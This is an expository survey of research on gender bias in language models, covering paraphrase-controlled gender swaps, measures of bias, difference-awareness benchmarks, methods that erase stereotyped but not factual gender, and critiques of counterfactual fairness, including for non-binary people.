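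In one case, a 28-year-old woman writes that she sometimes gets a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

### Gender swaps against paraphrases

Yang and colleagues first tried the method on 919 diagnosis questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA, after removing those in which gender is clinically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be chance ($p = 0.27$). A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% and 6.0%, which is weak evidence of a small effect of gender itself ($p = 0.038$).

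They then re-examined *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which contains patient cases in four altered versions. One swaps the patient's gender, one removes it, and the other two make the patient sound unsure or more expressive. The paper had excluded conditions specific to one gender and concluded that the changes in gender and style influenced language models more than doctors.

Yang and colleagues compared each alteration with its matched paraphrase on 100 cases, using two Llama 3.1 models, three triage questions and five measures of change. Five of the 120 resulting tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for expressive language in the smaller model and none for gender.

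They also tried a weaker control, which compares answers to each altered prompt with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt. Against this control, 14 of the 24 combinations of alteration, question and model had a significant effect, including two gender swaps in the larger model. For 12 of those 14, including both gender swaps, the effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase. Gemini's 0.4% repeat rate in *EQUITRIAGE* therefore shows that its flips after a gender swap are not random, but does not show that gender caused them.

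To check that the paraphrase control does not hide every effect of gender, Yang and colleagues asked the Llama models whether the patient was male. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 87% of cases with the smaller model and 96% with the larger one, far more often than paraphrasing did. The method can therefore detect a very large effect of gender, but this test shows little about how well it detects small ones.

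### Why measures of the same swap disagree

A model can have a real, consistent bias with almost no flips, as when Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" shifted by about −0.5 on Bias in Bios. The smaller Qwen3-8B is an even clearer case. On 1,724 biographies, its flip rate was only 0.3 points higher after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the evidence for a shift of about half a unit was overwhelming.

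A flip rate counts a case only if the preferred answer changes. A distributional distance instead measures how far the model's probabilities move. Yang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which builds on the KL divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's answer probabilities before and after the edit, and $M$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

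With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1. It captures changes too small to cause a flip but does not show their direction.

A regression estimates the direction. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the log-odds of "professor" for biography $i$, and let $d_i$ be 1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. The model is

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

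where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the change that the direction of the swap does not explain. If becoming female usually lowers the log-odds and becoming male usually raises them, $\beta$ is negative. Changes that favour women in some biographies and men in others cancel out.

The table shows how much the measures can differ. In these invented examples, every swap changes a male patient to a female one, and the percentages are the model's probability of answering "yes".

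| Effect of the swap | Flip rate | Average JSD | Average shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases fall from 95% to 92% | 0% | 0.003 | −0.50 |
| Half rise from 45% to 55%, half fall from 55% to 45% | 100% | 0.007 | 0 |
| Half rise from 70% to 95%, half fall from 95% to 70% | 0% | 0.085 | 0 |

The first model disadvantages women in every case, but a flip rate would not show this. The second reverses every decision without favouring either gender overall. In the third, the probabilities shift much more, but "yes" is always the more likely answer and the shifts cancel out.

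The best measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. Flips matter most to a patient, who receives a level rather than a probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence better detects whether an edit has any effect. Neither measure shows which gender benefits. The regression does, as does the female-to-male ratio in *EQUITRIAGE*, but the ratio uses only the cases that flip, so it needs a large sample when flips are rare.

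Tests that compare different people can disagree with tests that swap the gender of the same patient. In *EQUITRIAGE*, women and men whom DeepSeek placed at the same urgency level were admitted to hospital at rates that differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A hospital that checked only admission rates would have missed the bias found in the gender-swapped pairs.

### The conflict over DiscrimEval

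Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured some groups in DiscrimEval's yes/no decisions, and Christian and Mazor found effects of gender and race in two other models. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of these decisions on Llama 3.1, comparing 14 profiles with a 60-year-old white man. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the log-odds of "yes" averaged 0.33 higher when the person was a woman, 0.70 higher when non-binary and 1.00 higher when Black. But none of the 14 contrasts had an effect significantly different from that of a matched paraphrase.

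Yang and colleagues point out that they tested different models, so their result does not contradict the one for Claude 2.0. Their test was also different, measuring whether a profile changes the answers more than a paraphrase does, regardless of direction. A paraphrase might raise the log-odds by 1 in half of the decisions and lower them by 1 in the rest, while a profile raises them by 1 in every decision. The changes would be equally large, but only the profile would favour a group. They designed their Bias in Bios regression to detect such a pattern, but did not use it here because each contrast compares one profile with a fixed reference instead of swapping in both directions.

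They could still have subtracted the paraphrase's shift from the profile's shift in each decision and tested whether the average was zero. This test needs the paraphrase because rewording can also push answers in one direction. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant after correction, as were 18 of 28 comparisons between a text and its paraphrase. The present evidence neither establishes nor rules out group effects in Llama 3.1 on DiscrimEval.

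Other audits from 2026 have not settled the matter. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, although the test detected disparities they had planted. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured. However, the models almost always recognised an obvious audit, so they may behave differently in normal use.

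In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used practising doctors as the control. They tested five models on 6,232 versions of patient cases. Swapping or removing gender lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points in Llama-3.3-70B and 15.0 in DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the doctors' accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points on any of the three triage questions. In cases where most doctors gave the same advice before and after the edit, the models were still less stable than the doctors.

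This is good evidence that models are less consistent than doctors, but it does not isolate gender, because a model may react to changes in wording that doctors ignore. A swap turns women into men and men into women, so a model that favours one gender should gain accuracy on some cases and lose it on others. DeepSeek's accuracy in judging whether a patient needs to be seen in person fell from 82.8% to about 60% after every kind of edit, including changes of tone. The tone edits covered only some of the cases, but the pattern looks more like a general sensitivity to edited text than gender bias.

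Many audits still have no such control. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, placed descriptions such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before medical exam questions, and 20.3% of the answers changed. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which made their answers somewhat random, and the added words sometimes contradicted the case, as when one prompt introduced a 25-year-old woman as a 45-year-old man. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) observes that researchers rarely compare such figures with the share of answers that change when the prompt stays the same.

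### Limits of the paraphrase control

A paraphrase may change the meaning. A doctor could take a "fairly intense" ache more seriously than a "somewhat intense" one, and a model that does the same is responding to a difference in meaning. Such paraphrases inflate the comparison figure and make a real effect of gender harder to detect.

Small samples have the same effect. If a swap and a paraphrase each flipped 10 of 100 cases, with no overlap, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points. Comparing flip rates on MedPerturb could therefore miss an excess of several points, although the distributional measures are more sensitive. Even with the 919 MedQA questions, the result for the smaller model is compatible with a true excess of up to about 3 points, which would matter in a hospital with many thousands of patients.

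The more sensitive measures also need the model's probabilities. Many commercial services do not provide these, and the probabilities are hard to interpret when the answer is a long text instead of "yes" or "no". A researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times, as Yang and colleagues did for the weaker control, but this costs more and is less precise.

### What a debiasing method has to show

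A debiasing method can lower the flip rate after a gender swap just by making a model less sensitive to all changes in wording. The larger of the two MedQA models had a flip rate of 7.4% after a gender swap, half the smaller model's 14.9%. Neither model was a debiased version of the other, but if these were results from before and after debiasing, the method would look very successful. However, the flip rate after a gender swap exceeded the rate after a paraphrase by 1.4 points in the larger model and 0.8 points in the smaller one, so there is no sign that the larger model reacts less to gender itself.

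A fairer test measures both flip rates before and after debiasing. If $F_{\text{swap}}$ is the flip rate after a gender swap and $F_{\text{para}}$ the rate after a matched paraphrase, the improvement specific to gender is roughly

$$\left(F_{\text{swap}} - F_{\text{para}}\right)_{\text{before}} - \left(F_{\text{swap}} - F_{\text{para}}\right)_{\text{after}}$$

For example, a method might cut the flip rate from 15% to 6% after a swap and from 14% to 5% after a paraphrase. The flip rate after a swap falls by 60%, but it is 1 point higher than the rate after a paraphrase both before and after the method is applied, so the formula gives 0. This result is approximate because the same case may flip after both kinds of edit.

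The formula can also miss a bias that causes few flips. For a model like Qwen3-32B, whose bias appears almost entirely in its probabilities, a developer would need to show that debiasing moves the regression coefficient $\beta$ closer to zero. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the debiasing prompt improved Gemini's female-to-male ratio without changing its flip rate, so a test based on flips alone would have shown no benefit.

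A method that only reduces sensitivity to wording can still help patients, since their care should not depend on how someone phrases their symptoms. It also means fewer decisions change with gender, as Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness to an individual requires. But if the remaining changes still go mostly against women, as DeepSeek's did, the model continues to disadvantage them.

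## When the right answer depends on gender

A response is identity-sensitive if its correct content depends on the gender or other identity of the person concerned. Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and a model that gave the same answer when asked for the first man to win one would be wrong. A 60-year-old man who asks which cancer tests to consider should hear about prostate screening, which is irrelevant to most women his age. US law has historically made men but not women liable for the military draft.

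Debiasing usually pushes a model towards equal answers, which can do harm when the right answer depends on gender. Young and Matthews largely avoided this problem in their triage test by leaving out pregnancy and complaints about organs that only one sex has, but a model in a real hospital would have to handle such cases too.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give two examples from January 2025. They warned Anthropic's Claude not to rely on gender stereotypes and asked whether the army could require John to do more push-ups than Mary. Claude replied, incorrectly under the law, that both would have to meet the same standard. After a similar warning, Google's Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. The warnings may have caused these answers, but confirming that would require asking the same questions without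 them.

### Questions about facts and questions about values

Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to recognise meaningful differences between groups. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 count any difference in treatment as bias. A model that ignored gender completely could score very well on those 32.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of benchmark. Descriptive benchmarks, such as BBQ, have answers based on facts. Normative benchmarks, such as DiscrimEval, have answers based on values, for example that equally qualified people should have the same chance of a loan. Correlation benchmarks, such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure associations without specifying whether the model should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. They consider this too vague for testing difference awareness,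 so they wrote four descriptive and four normative benchmarks.

| Subject | Kind | Example in which the groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries had a higher share of Christians? |
| Occupations | Descriptive | Which group was overrepresented in a given job? |
| Law | Descriptive | May a shop that bans headwear turn away a baseball cap or a hijab at a job interview? |
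| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group in Mexico has the better claim to asylum? |
| Assumptions | Normative | Is it more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair, or one with a briefcase, failed to understand? |
| Offensive remarks | Normative | Which of two remarks about different groups is more harmful? |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Should there be more effort to recruit one of two groups into a well-paid job? |
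| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet at a costume party? |

Each benchmark has 1,000 questions of this type and 1,000 in which the model should treat both groups the same. The counterpart to the war bonnet question, for example, is about a tiara, which anyone may wear. Without such questions, a model could score well by always picking a group.

Two of the normative benchmarks may be easier than they look. The affirmative action questions that call for a distinction are all about jobs paying at least 1.25 times the median wage, while the equal-treatment questions are all about jobs paying less than 0.85 times the median, so a model could tell them apart by pay alone. Similarly, the benchmark of offensive remarks uses harmless sentences for its equal-treatment questions.

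People can also dispute the normative answers. Someone who opposes affirmative action would say that no group needs extra effort in any job. Wang and colleagues state the value behind each normative benchmark, so users can leave out any benchmark whose value they reject.

### Two scores for difference awareness

For the questions that call for a distinction, let $A$ be the number of times the model picks the right group, $B$ the number of times it picks the wrong group and $C$ the number of times it answers that there is no difference. For the equal-treatment questions, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers of times it wrongly picks the first or the second group. The two scores are

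$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A + B + C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + D + E}$$

DiffAware is the share of necessary distinctions that the model gets right. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model also makes distinctions where it should not. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both. These invented models show why one needs both scores:

| Model | $A$ | $D + E$ | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
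|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks a group, and the right one if there is one | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hardly ever picks a group | 100 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Usually right on both kinds of question | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models from 2024, two each from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest on BBQ and DiscrimEval, with scores between 0.95 and 1.0 on a scale where 1 is ideal. On the new benchmarks, the same two models rarely got above 0.75 on either score.

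Models with more general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. One possible reason is that the more capable models were less likely to pick a group at all, like the second model in the table. In five models for which Wang and colleagues could compare the two, the instruction-tuned version did better than the base version on both scores, so fine-tuning after pretraining is not simply to blame.

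The published scores combine questions about gender, race, religion and other attributes, so they do not measure how well a model handles gender alone. Demir and colleagues later reused three of the benchmarks, keeping only the items that compare women with men or black people with white people. Of these items, 910 were about gender.

### What debiasing prompts did to the scores

Wang and colleagues added four debiasing prompts from earlier research to three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, and far more on the normative benchmarks than on the descriptive ones. The exception was the asylum benchmark, perhaps because the prompts made the models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. Even some factual answers changed. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation might now answer that neither women nor men were.

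One of the four prompts was Tamkin and colleagues' instruction to decide as if the personal details were missing, which had looked very effective on DiscrimEval. A model that follows this instruction cannot correctly answer which group is overrepresented in a job, so a lower score is partly a result of following the prompt. Another prompt told the model only to give an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. Labour statistics are not stereotypes, so a wrong answer after that prompt is a clearer failure.

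Some of these scores are very sensitive to wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that across 22 combinations of prompts, Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 on affirmative action and from 0.14 to 0.71 on occupations, but only from 0.22 to 0.34 on law. Testing a neutral prompt of similar length would have shown how much of each drop in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from the added text alone. But the drops were so consistent across prompts and models that wording is unlikely to explain them all.

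Wang and colleagues also tried three prompts with the opposite aim, one of which stated that treating groups fairly does not mean treating them the same. These prompts raised DiffAware on the normative benchmarks but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also made more distinctions where none were appropriate. A general instruction can make a model more or less likely to distinguish between groups, but it does not seem to make the model better at recognizing when to do so.

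### Whether models lack the ability or fail to use it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. These questions require a model to work out whether a difference between groups matters and what follows from it. Zhang and colleagues separate these steps by having the model first decide whether the case calls for equal or different treatment, then answer the question based on that decision.

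The ten models tested on the four normative benchmarks ranged from one with 4 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. It nearly always did better than a prompt that explained both principles but asked for the answer in one step, so the separation itself seems to help.

That count covers only DiffAware, and Wang and colleagues showed with their prompts that a model can also raise this score by distinguishing between groups more often. Zhang and colleagues also found that models sometimes still defaulted to equal treatment, but at the first step. When they corrected a model's first decision, its final answers did not always improve and sometimes got worse. This suggests that the models have some other weakness besides failing to recognise when a difference matters.

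### Stereotyped and factual gender in the next word

The right next word in a sentence can depend on gender. A fair model should assign "he" and "she" about equal probability after "The salesperson laughed because", but it should strongly favour "he" after "The king laughed because". Factual gender is gender that a text states or a word entails, as "king" does, and a debiasing method should preserve it.

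Training on swapped text keeps pronouns matched to the person they refer to fairly well, because the swap turns a sentence about a king and his crown into one about a queen and her crown. Gupta and colleagues' blending does not, because it makes no exception for pronouns.

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) developed 2DAMA to remove stereotypes from a model's weights while keeping factual gender information. They ran each model on prompts about 219 occupations that people associate with one gender, and on prompts with 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". This let them identify which directions in the model's internal representations vary with stereotyped gender and which vary with factual gender.

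The method builds on LEACE, a way to erase a concept from a representation. If $X$ is the representation and $Z$ the stereotype signal, LEACE finds the matrix $P$ that solves

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\,\|PX - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Cov}(PX, Z) = 0$$

The constraint removes every linear connection with the stereotype, and the first part keeps the representation as close to the original as possible. This would fully preserve factual gender if stereotyped and factual gender were encoded in entirely separate directions. In practice they overlap, so 2DAMA leaves unchanged the directions that encode far more factual than stereotyped gender.

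To measure the result, Limisiewicz and colleagues computed $y$, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she", for words that they had not used for debiasing. They then fitted

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

where $x_s$ and $x_f$ are human ratings of how male or female a word is by stereotype and by definition. The coefficients $a_s$ and $a_f$ show how strongly each kind of gender affects the model's choice of pronoun. Ideally, $a_s$ would fall to 0 and $a_f$ would stay the same.

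| Model | Version | Stereotyped gender ($a_s$) | Factual gender ($a_f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.234 | 0.311 |
| | Erasure without protection | 0.118 | 0.171 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| | Erasure without protection | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| | Erasure without protection | 0.084 | 0.157 |
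| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 |

2DAMA reduced the effect of stereotypes by 45% to 51%, but also that of factual gender by 36% to 40%. The protection clearly helped in Llama 2 13B, where it restored 0.047 of the factual effect and only 0.021 of the stereotyped one. In Llama 3 8B it restored about 0.05 of each, so there it mostly weakened the erasure.

2DAMA removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, and between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender, from the 12 layers it edited in Llama 2 13B. Stereotypes still had about half of their original effect on pronouns, presumably because they reach the output through other layers or in forms that a linear method cannot detect. Other abilities declined modestly, with accuracy on a reasoning test falling by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

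Translations get worse when a model loses factual gender information. Czech has different words for a male and a female doctor, so a translator has to take the person's gender from the English sentence. In one translation model, the accuracy gap between male and female characters rose from 2.1 points to 17.7 after erasure without protecting factual gender, and to 14.6 with 2DAMA. A setting that preserves more factual gender kept the gap to 7.2 points but reduced stereotyping less.

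### Removing the neurons behind a stereotype

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, studied how much a model uses the same parts for stereotyped and factual gender. Their dataset pairs prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", where only a stereotype suggests "she", with prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of "sister". They also count names like Mary as factual gender, although a name only suggests a gender. Like Limisiewicz and colleagues, they focus on female and male words.

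They first looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. A circuit is a small part of a model's network that can reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a task by itself. Circuits found with stereotyped prompts also worked well on factual prompts, and vice versa. In Llama, one circuit found with stereotyped prompts fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts such as "She identifies as". Some overlap is expected, since both tasks end with a choice between the same few words.

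Next, the researchers identified the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions and set their outputs to zero. The table shows the probabilities Llama then assigned to the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they".

| Prompts | Neurons removed | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0 | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
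| Stereotyped | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual | 0 | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

On stereotyped prompts, the model shifted towards neutral words, which looks like successful debiasing. On factual prompts, it also became more likely to use the wrong gender, which it preferred in 5.5% of them, compared with none before. A benchmark with only stereotyped prompts would not detect these errors.

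DiFair, an older test, includes sentences that reveal a person's gender and neutral sentences that don't. Removing just ten neurons reduced the gap in probability between female and male words from 45.6 to 40.3 points in the gendered sentences. In the neutral ones, where a smaller gap would be better, it fell only from 6.5 to 5.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled. Removing 50 neurons lowered the expected gender's probability by 21 points on stereotyped prompts and by 12 on factual ones, so the overlap is not complete. But removing only stereotype-specific neurons was not enough to change the model's final predictions, so there seems to be no separate set of stereotype neurons that a developer could switch off. Removing five neurons from OLMo also made its output less grammatical. Across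 a set of prompts that call for a personal pronoun, the number of times such pronouns appeared among the model's ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130, and verbs became more common.

### Whether anyone can change gender and nothing else

Changing a pronoun is easy, but it is less clear what it would mean to change a person's gender and leave everything else the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this idea rests on a misunderstanding of what sex is. They mainly criticize the kind of causal models that Kusner and colleagues use to define counterfactual fairness.

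In a well-known example from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of women. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. A causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department. To find the direct effect, one imagines changing an applicant's sex while the department stays the same. This assumes modularity, meaning that one can alter each causal link without affecting the others.

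Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex is modular in this way. More men than women apply to study maths, and people associate maths with men. In their view, such patterns are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, not just results of a person's sex. If the patterns vanished, sex would mean something different, and its effect in that imaginary world would not show whether admissions in ours are discriminatory. Similarly, an individual Catholic may never go to Mass, but if all Catholics began attending Saturday services at a synagogue instead, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion.

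They support this with a moral argument. Rejecting applicants for having attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because sex affects how people treat each other in many areas of life and earlobes do not. An analysis that reduces sex to a physical trait therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong.

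The objection also matters in practice for text. Suppose a biography mentions a two-year career break at age 32. Many readers would guess that a woman had taken maternity leave and that a man had been ill or out of work. Swapping the person's gender keeps the career break but changes what readers infer from it.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make a related argument, mainly about race, and say that similar arguments apply to gender. To assess the claim that Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina, one needs a theory of what being Latina is. They argue that one can perhaps change this while keeping everything else about her the same only by treating race as a biological trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated. One must also decide which imaginary Nora to consider. She might have the real Nora's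 income or the income she would probably have had if she had grown up in another group, and the claim could be true in one case and false in the other.

Kusner and colleagues suggested that an experiment could change only how others perceive a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of that perception either. They do not rule out counterfactuals altogether, but they want developers to state which theory of race or gender they use, why they chose it and what it might leave out.

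Garg and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. This works as a defence of the experiment, because anyone can run both versions of the text through the classifier, and if the score jumps when "gay" replaces "straight", the word made the difference. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that one can describe an unusual Catholic to a decision-maker and see what happens, but they dispute what the result shows about discrimination.

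If swapping a gendered word changes the output, the model is reacting to that word. To call the reaction unfair, we also have to argue that the word should not matter in that case. This is easy to argue for a loan. If a lender refuses a woman but would have approved the same application from a man, she has a legitimate complaint, whatever the correct theory of gender. It is harder to argue for medical advice, where sex may be relevant. Equal outputs do not establish fairness either, because a model that penalises career breaks equally for everyone could still disadvantage women, who may take more of them.

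### Swaps that deserve a different label

Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs that should not get the same result. On internet forums, "That's so gay" is often an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a toxicity classifier should score them differently. A similar example for gender is "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women", a remark in the data behind Wang and colleagues' benchmark. It implies that women are less qualified. The same remark about men does less harm because there is no comparable stereotype about them. Counterfactual data augmentation would give the swapped remark the original label, which could add an error to the training data.

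Garg and colleagues compared augmentation with two other methods. One replaces all identity words with the same placeholder. The other, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the classifier scores two versions of a comment differently:

$$\sum_x J\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\big|g(x) - g(x')\big|$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary loss, $g$ is the log-odds that a comment is toxic, $x'$ is a randomly chosen swapped version of $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

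For harmless comments, the penalty nearly eliminated the difference between the scores of two versions of a comment. The average difference was 0.140 in the original classifier, 0.127 with augmentation and 0.002 with the strongest penalty. With the penalty, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 14%. With the placeholder, both scored 61%, so the classifier treated the two groups equally but rated both harmless sentences as probably toxic.

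But the penalty also made the classifier treat toxic comments and their swapped versions alike, reducing the average difference from 0.241 to 0.004. Among comments with identity words, the classifier trained with the penalty missed 83 toxic ones that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, compared with none of the 20. The usual measure of overall performance hardly changed, so it didn't reveal this problem.

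Garg and colleagues then applied the penalty only to harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer, but the difference for toxic comments still fell to 0.029. With the strongest penalty, the classifier learned nearly the same representation for all the identity words in training (their average cosine similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.25 originally), so it could hardly distinguish them in any comment. Leaving asymmetric pairs out of training was therefore not enough to keep the predictions for those pairs different. An alternative is to also train on pairs that should differ, and Demir and colleagues label their pairs as invariant, dependent or agnostic for this purpose.

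## People whom a male–female swap leaves out

Most gender swaps use two-column lists of male and female words, which have no entry for singular "they" or for neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze"). Many non-binary people, whose gender is not simply male or female, use these pronouns. Many transgender people use "he" or "she", but a two-column list can still leave them out because of the other words it groups with each pronoun.

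### What a model learns from two columns

Suppose the corpus with 80 sentences about male engineers and 20 about female ones also had 5 that use singular "they" for an engineer. Adding swapped copies balances women and men, but the share of "they" is still just under 5%, and any pronoun missing from the corpus is still missing. Gupta and colleagues' blending has the same gap. A sentence with no word from the list has no swapped version, so the student model learns the teacher model's predictions for it unchanged.

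In real text the imbalance is far greater. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, counted about 15 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia, 4.8 million of "she" and 4,500 of "xe". Adding a gender-swapped copy of the whole text would take "she" from about 1,100 times as common as "xe" to 2,200 times. The 4,500 figure overstates how often "xe" was used as a pronoun, because most of those uses were the name of an organisation. "They" was about as common as "she", but was often plural.

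Male–female swaps tend to leave out transgender people. A program that swaps names as well as pronouns turns Laura into Anthony whenever it turns "she" into "he", so the new text contains hardly any men with women's names. Researchers also tend to discard swaps that look medically impossible, such as those involving Young and Matthews' patients with ovarian complaints, although a transgender man may have ovaries.

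### Misgendering and erasure

Dev and colleagues gave an early, detailed account of the resulting harms, including misgendering (referring to someone with a gendered word that does not match their gender) and erasure (denying or obscuring that non-binary people exist, for instance by sorting everyone into male and female). They surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. For each of three language tasks, more than 84% could think of a harmful outcome. For example, a translation program might use masculine words for a patient, so that nobody asks about pregnancy before prescribing a drug. Because the sample was small and almost entirely white, the survey shows what kinds of harm people foresee but not how common those harms are.

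Adding a third column would not be enough. Nearly a third of the survey's respondents used more than one set of pronouns. Pronouns also don't reliably indicate a person's gender; some non-binary people, for example, use "she".

In one test, Dev and colleagues gave BERT a sentence about someone going to hospital for "his", "her", "their", "xir" or "zir" appointment and had it fill in the pronoun at the start of the next sentence. BERT chose the correct pronoun in 86% of cases for "he", 79% for "she", 52% for "they" and 0% for "xe" or "ze", which are not in its vocabulary.

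In word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, most occupations had no strong link to words such as "nonbinary". But the nearest neighbours of "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless", while those of "man" included "good" and "great". A test of job stereotypes, the usual target of gender swaps, would miss this bias.

### An audit of sixteen models

Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, start from the philosopher Judith Butler's argument that language helps to create gender categories as well as describing them. They derive three requirements for a language model:

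- It should not treat gender as the same thing as biological sex.
- It should have meaningful representations of all terms for gender identities.
- It should not attach harmful stereotypes to any of these terms.

They tested 16 open models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families, with 60 million to 70 billion parameters. For the first two requirements, they used openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and computed the probability of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term from Indigenous North American cultures.

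All 16 models linked sex characteristics to "a man" and "a woman" in the conventional way, and larger models did so more strongly (the rank correlation with size was 0.89). It is debatable whether this is a fault. Writers mostly mention testosterone when discussing men, so a model that predicts their writing well will learn the link. Hafner and colleagues in effect reply that a model with millions of users also influences what people consider normal.

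The results for the second requirement are harder to defend. Non-binary people are a minority, so a low probability for "nonbinary" would prove little by itself. The researchers therefore compared each term with 47 random nouns that do not describe people, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". In the largest T5 model, all five terms for transgender and gender-diverse people were less likely than the median noun. In Mixtral-8x7B, this was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". The models apparently associated these words only weakly with people. Tokenization could explain part of the gap, because a word split into several rare tokens tends to get a low probability, but the nouns were also fairly long.

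For stereotypes, the researchers used 40 terms for mental conditions and 70 for physical ones. For an illness $i$ and a gender term $g$, they computed

$$\log P(i \mid \text{The person who is } g \text{ has}) - \log P(i \mid \text{The person who is a man has})$$

A positive value means the model links the illness more closely to $g$ than to "a man". For the transgender and gender-diverse terms, the values were consistently higher for mental than physical conditions. For "a woman", this was true only in some model families. The illnesses with the highest values included post-traumatic stress, panic disorder and anorexia. Hafner and colleagues did not compare these associations with actual rates of illness, so some may reflect real differences. The associations could still do harm if a medical system attributed a patient's physical symptoms to mental illness. None of the 16 models met all three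 requirements.

### Can balancing men and women harm others?

Hafner and colleagues also argue that aligning a model along the labels "man" and "woman" could distort or suppress its representations of other identities. A method that only compares "he" with "she" does nothing to preserve the difference between "nonbinary" and "genderfluid", and a test with two genders would not detect the loss. The argument is plausible, but they tested no debiased models.

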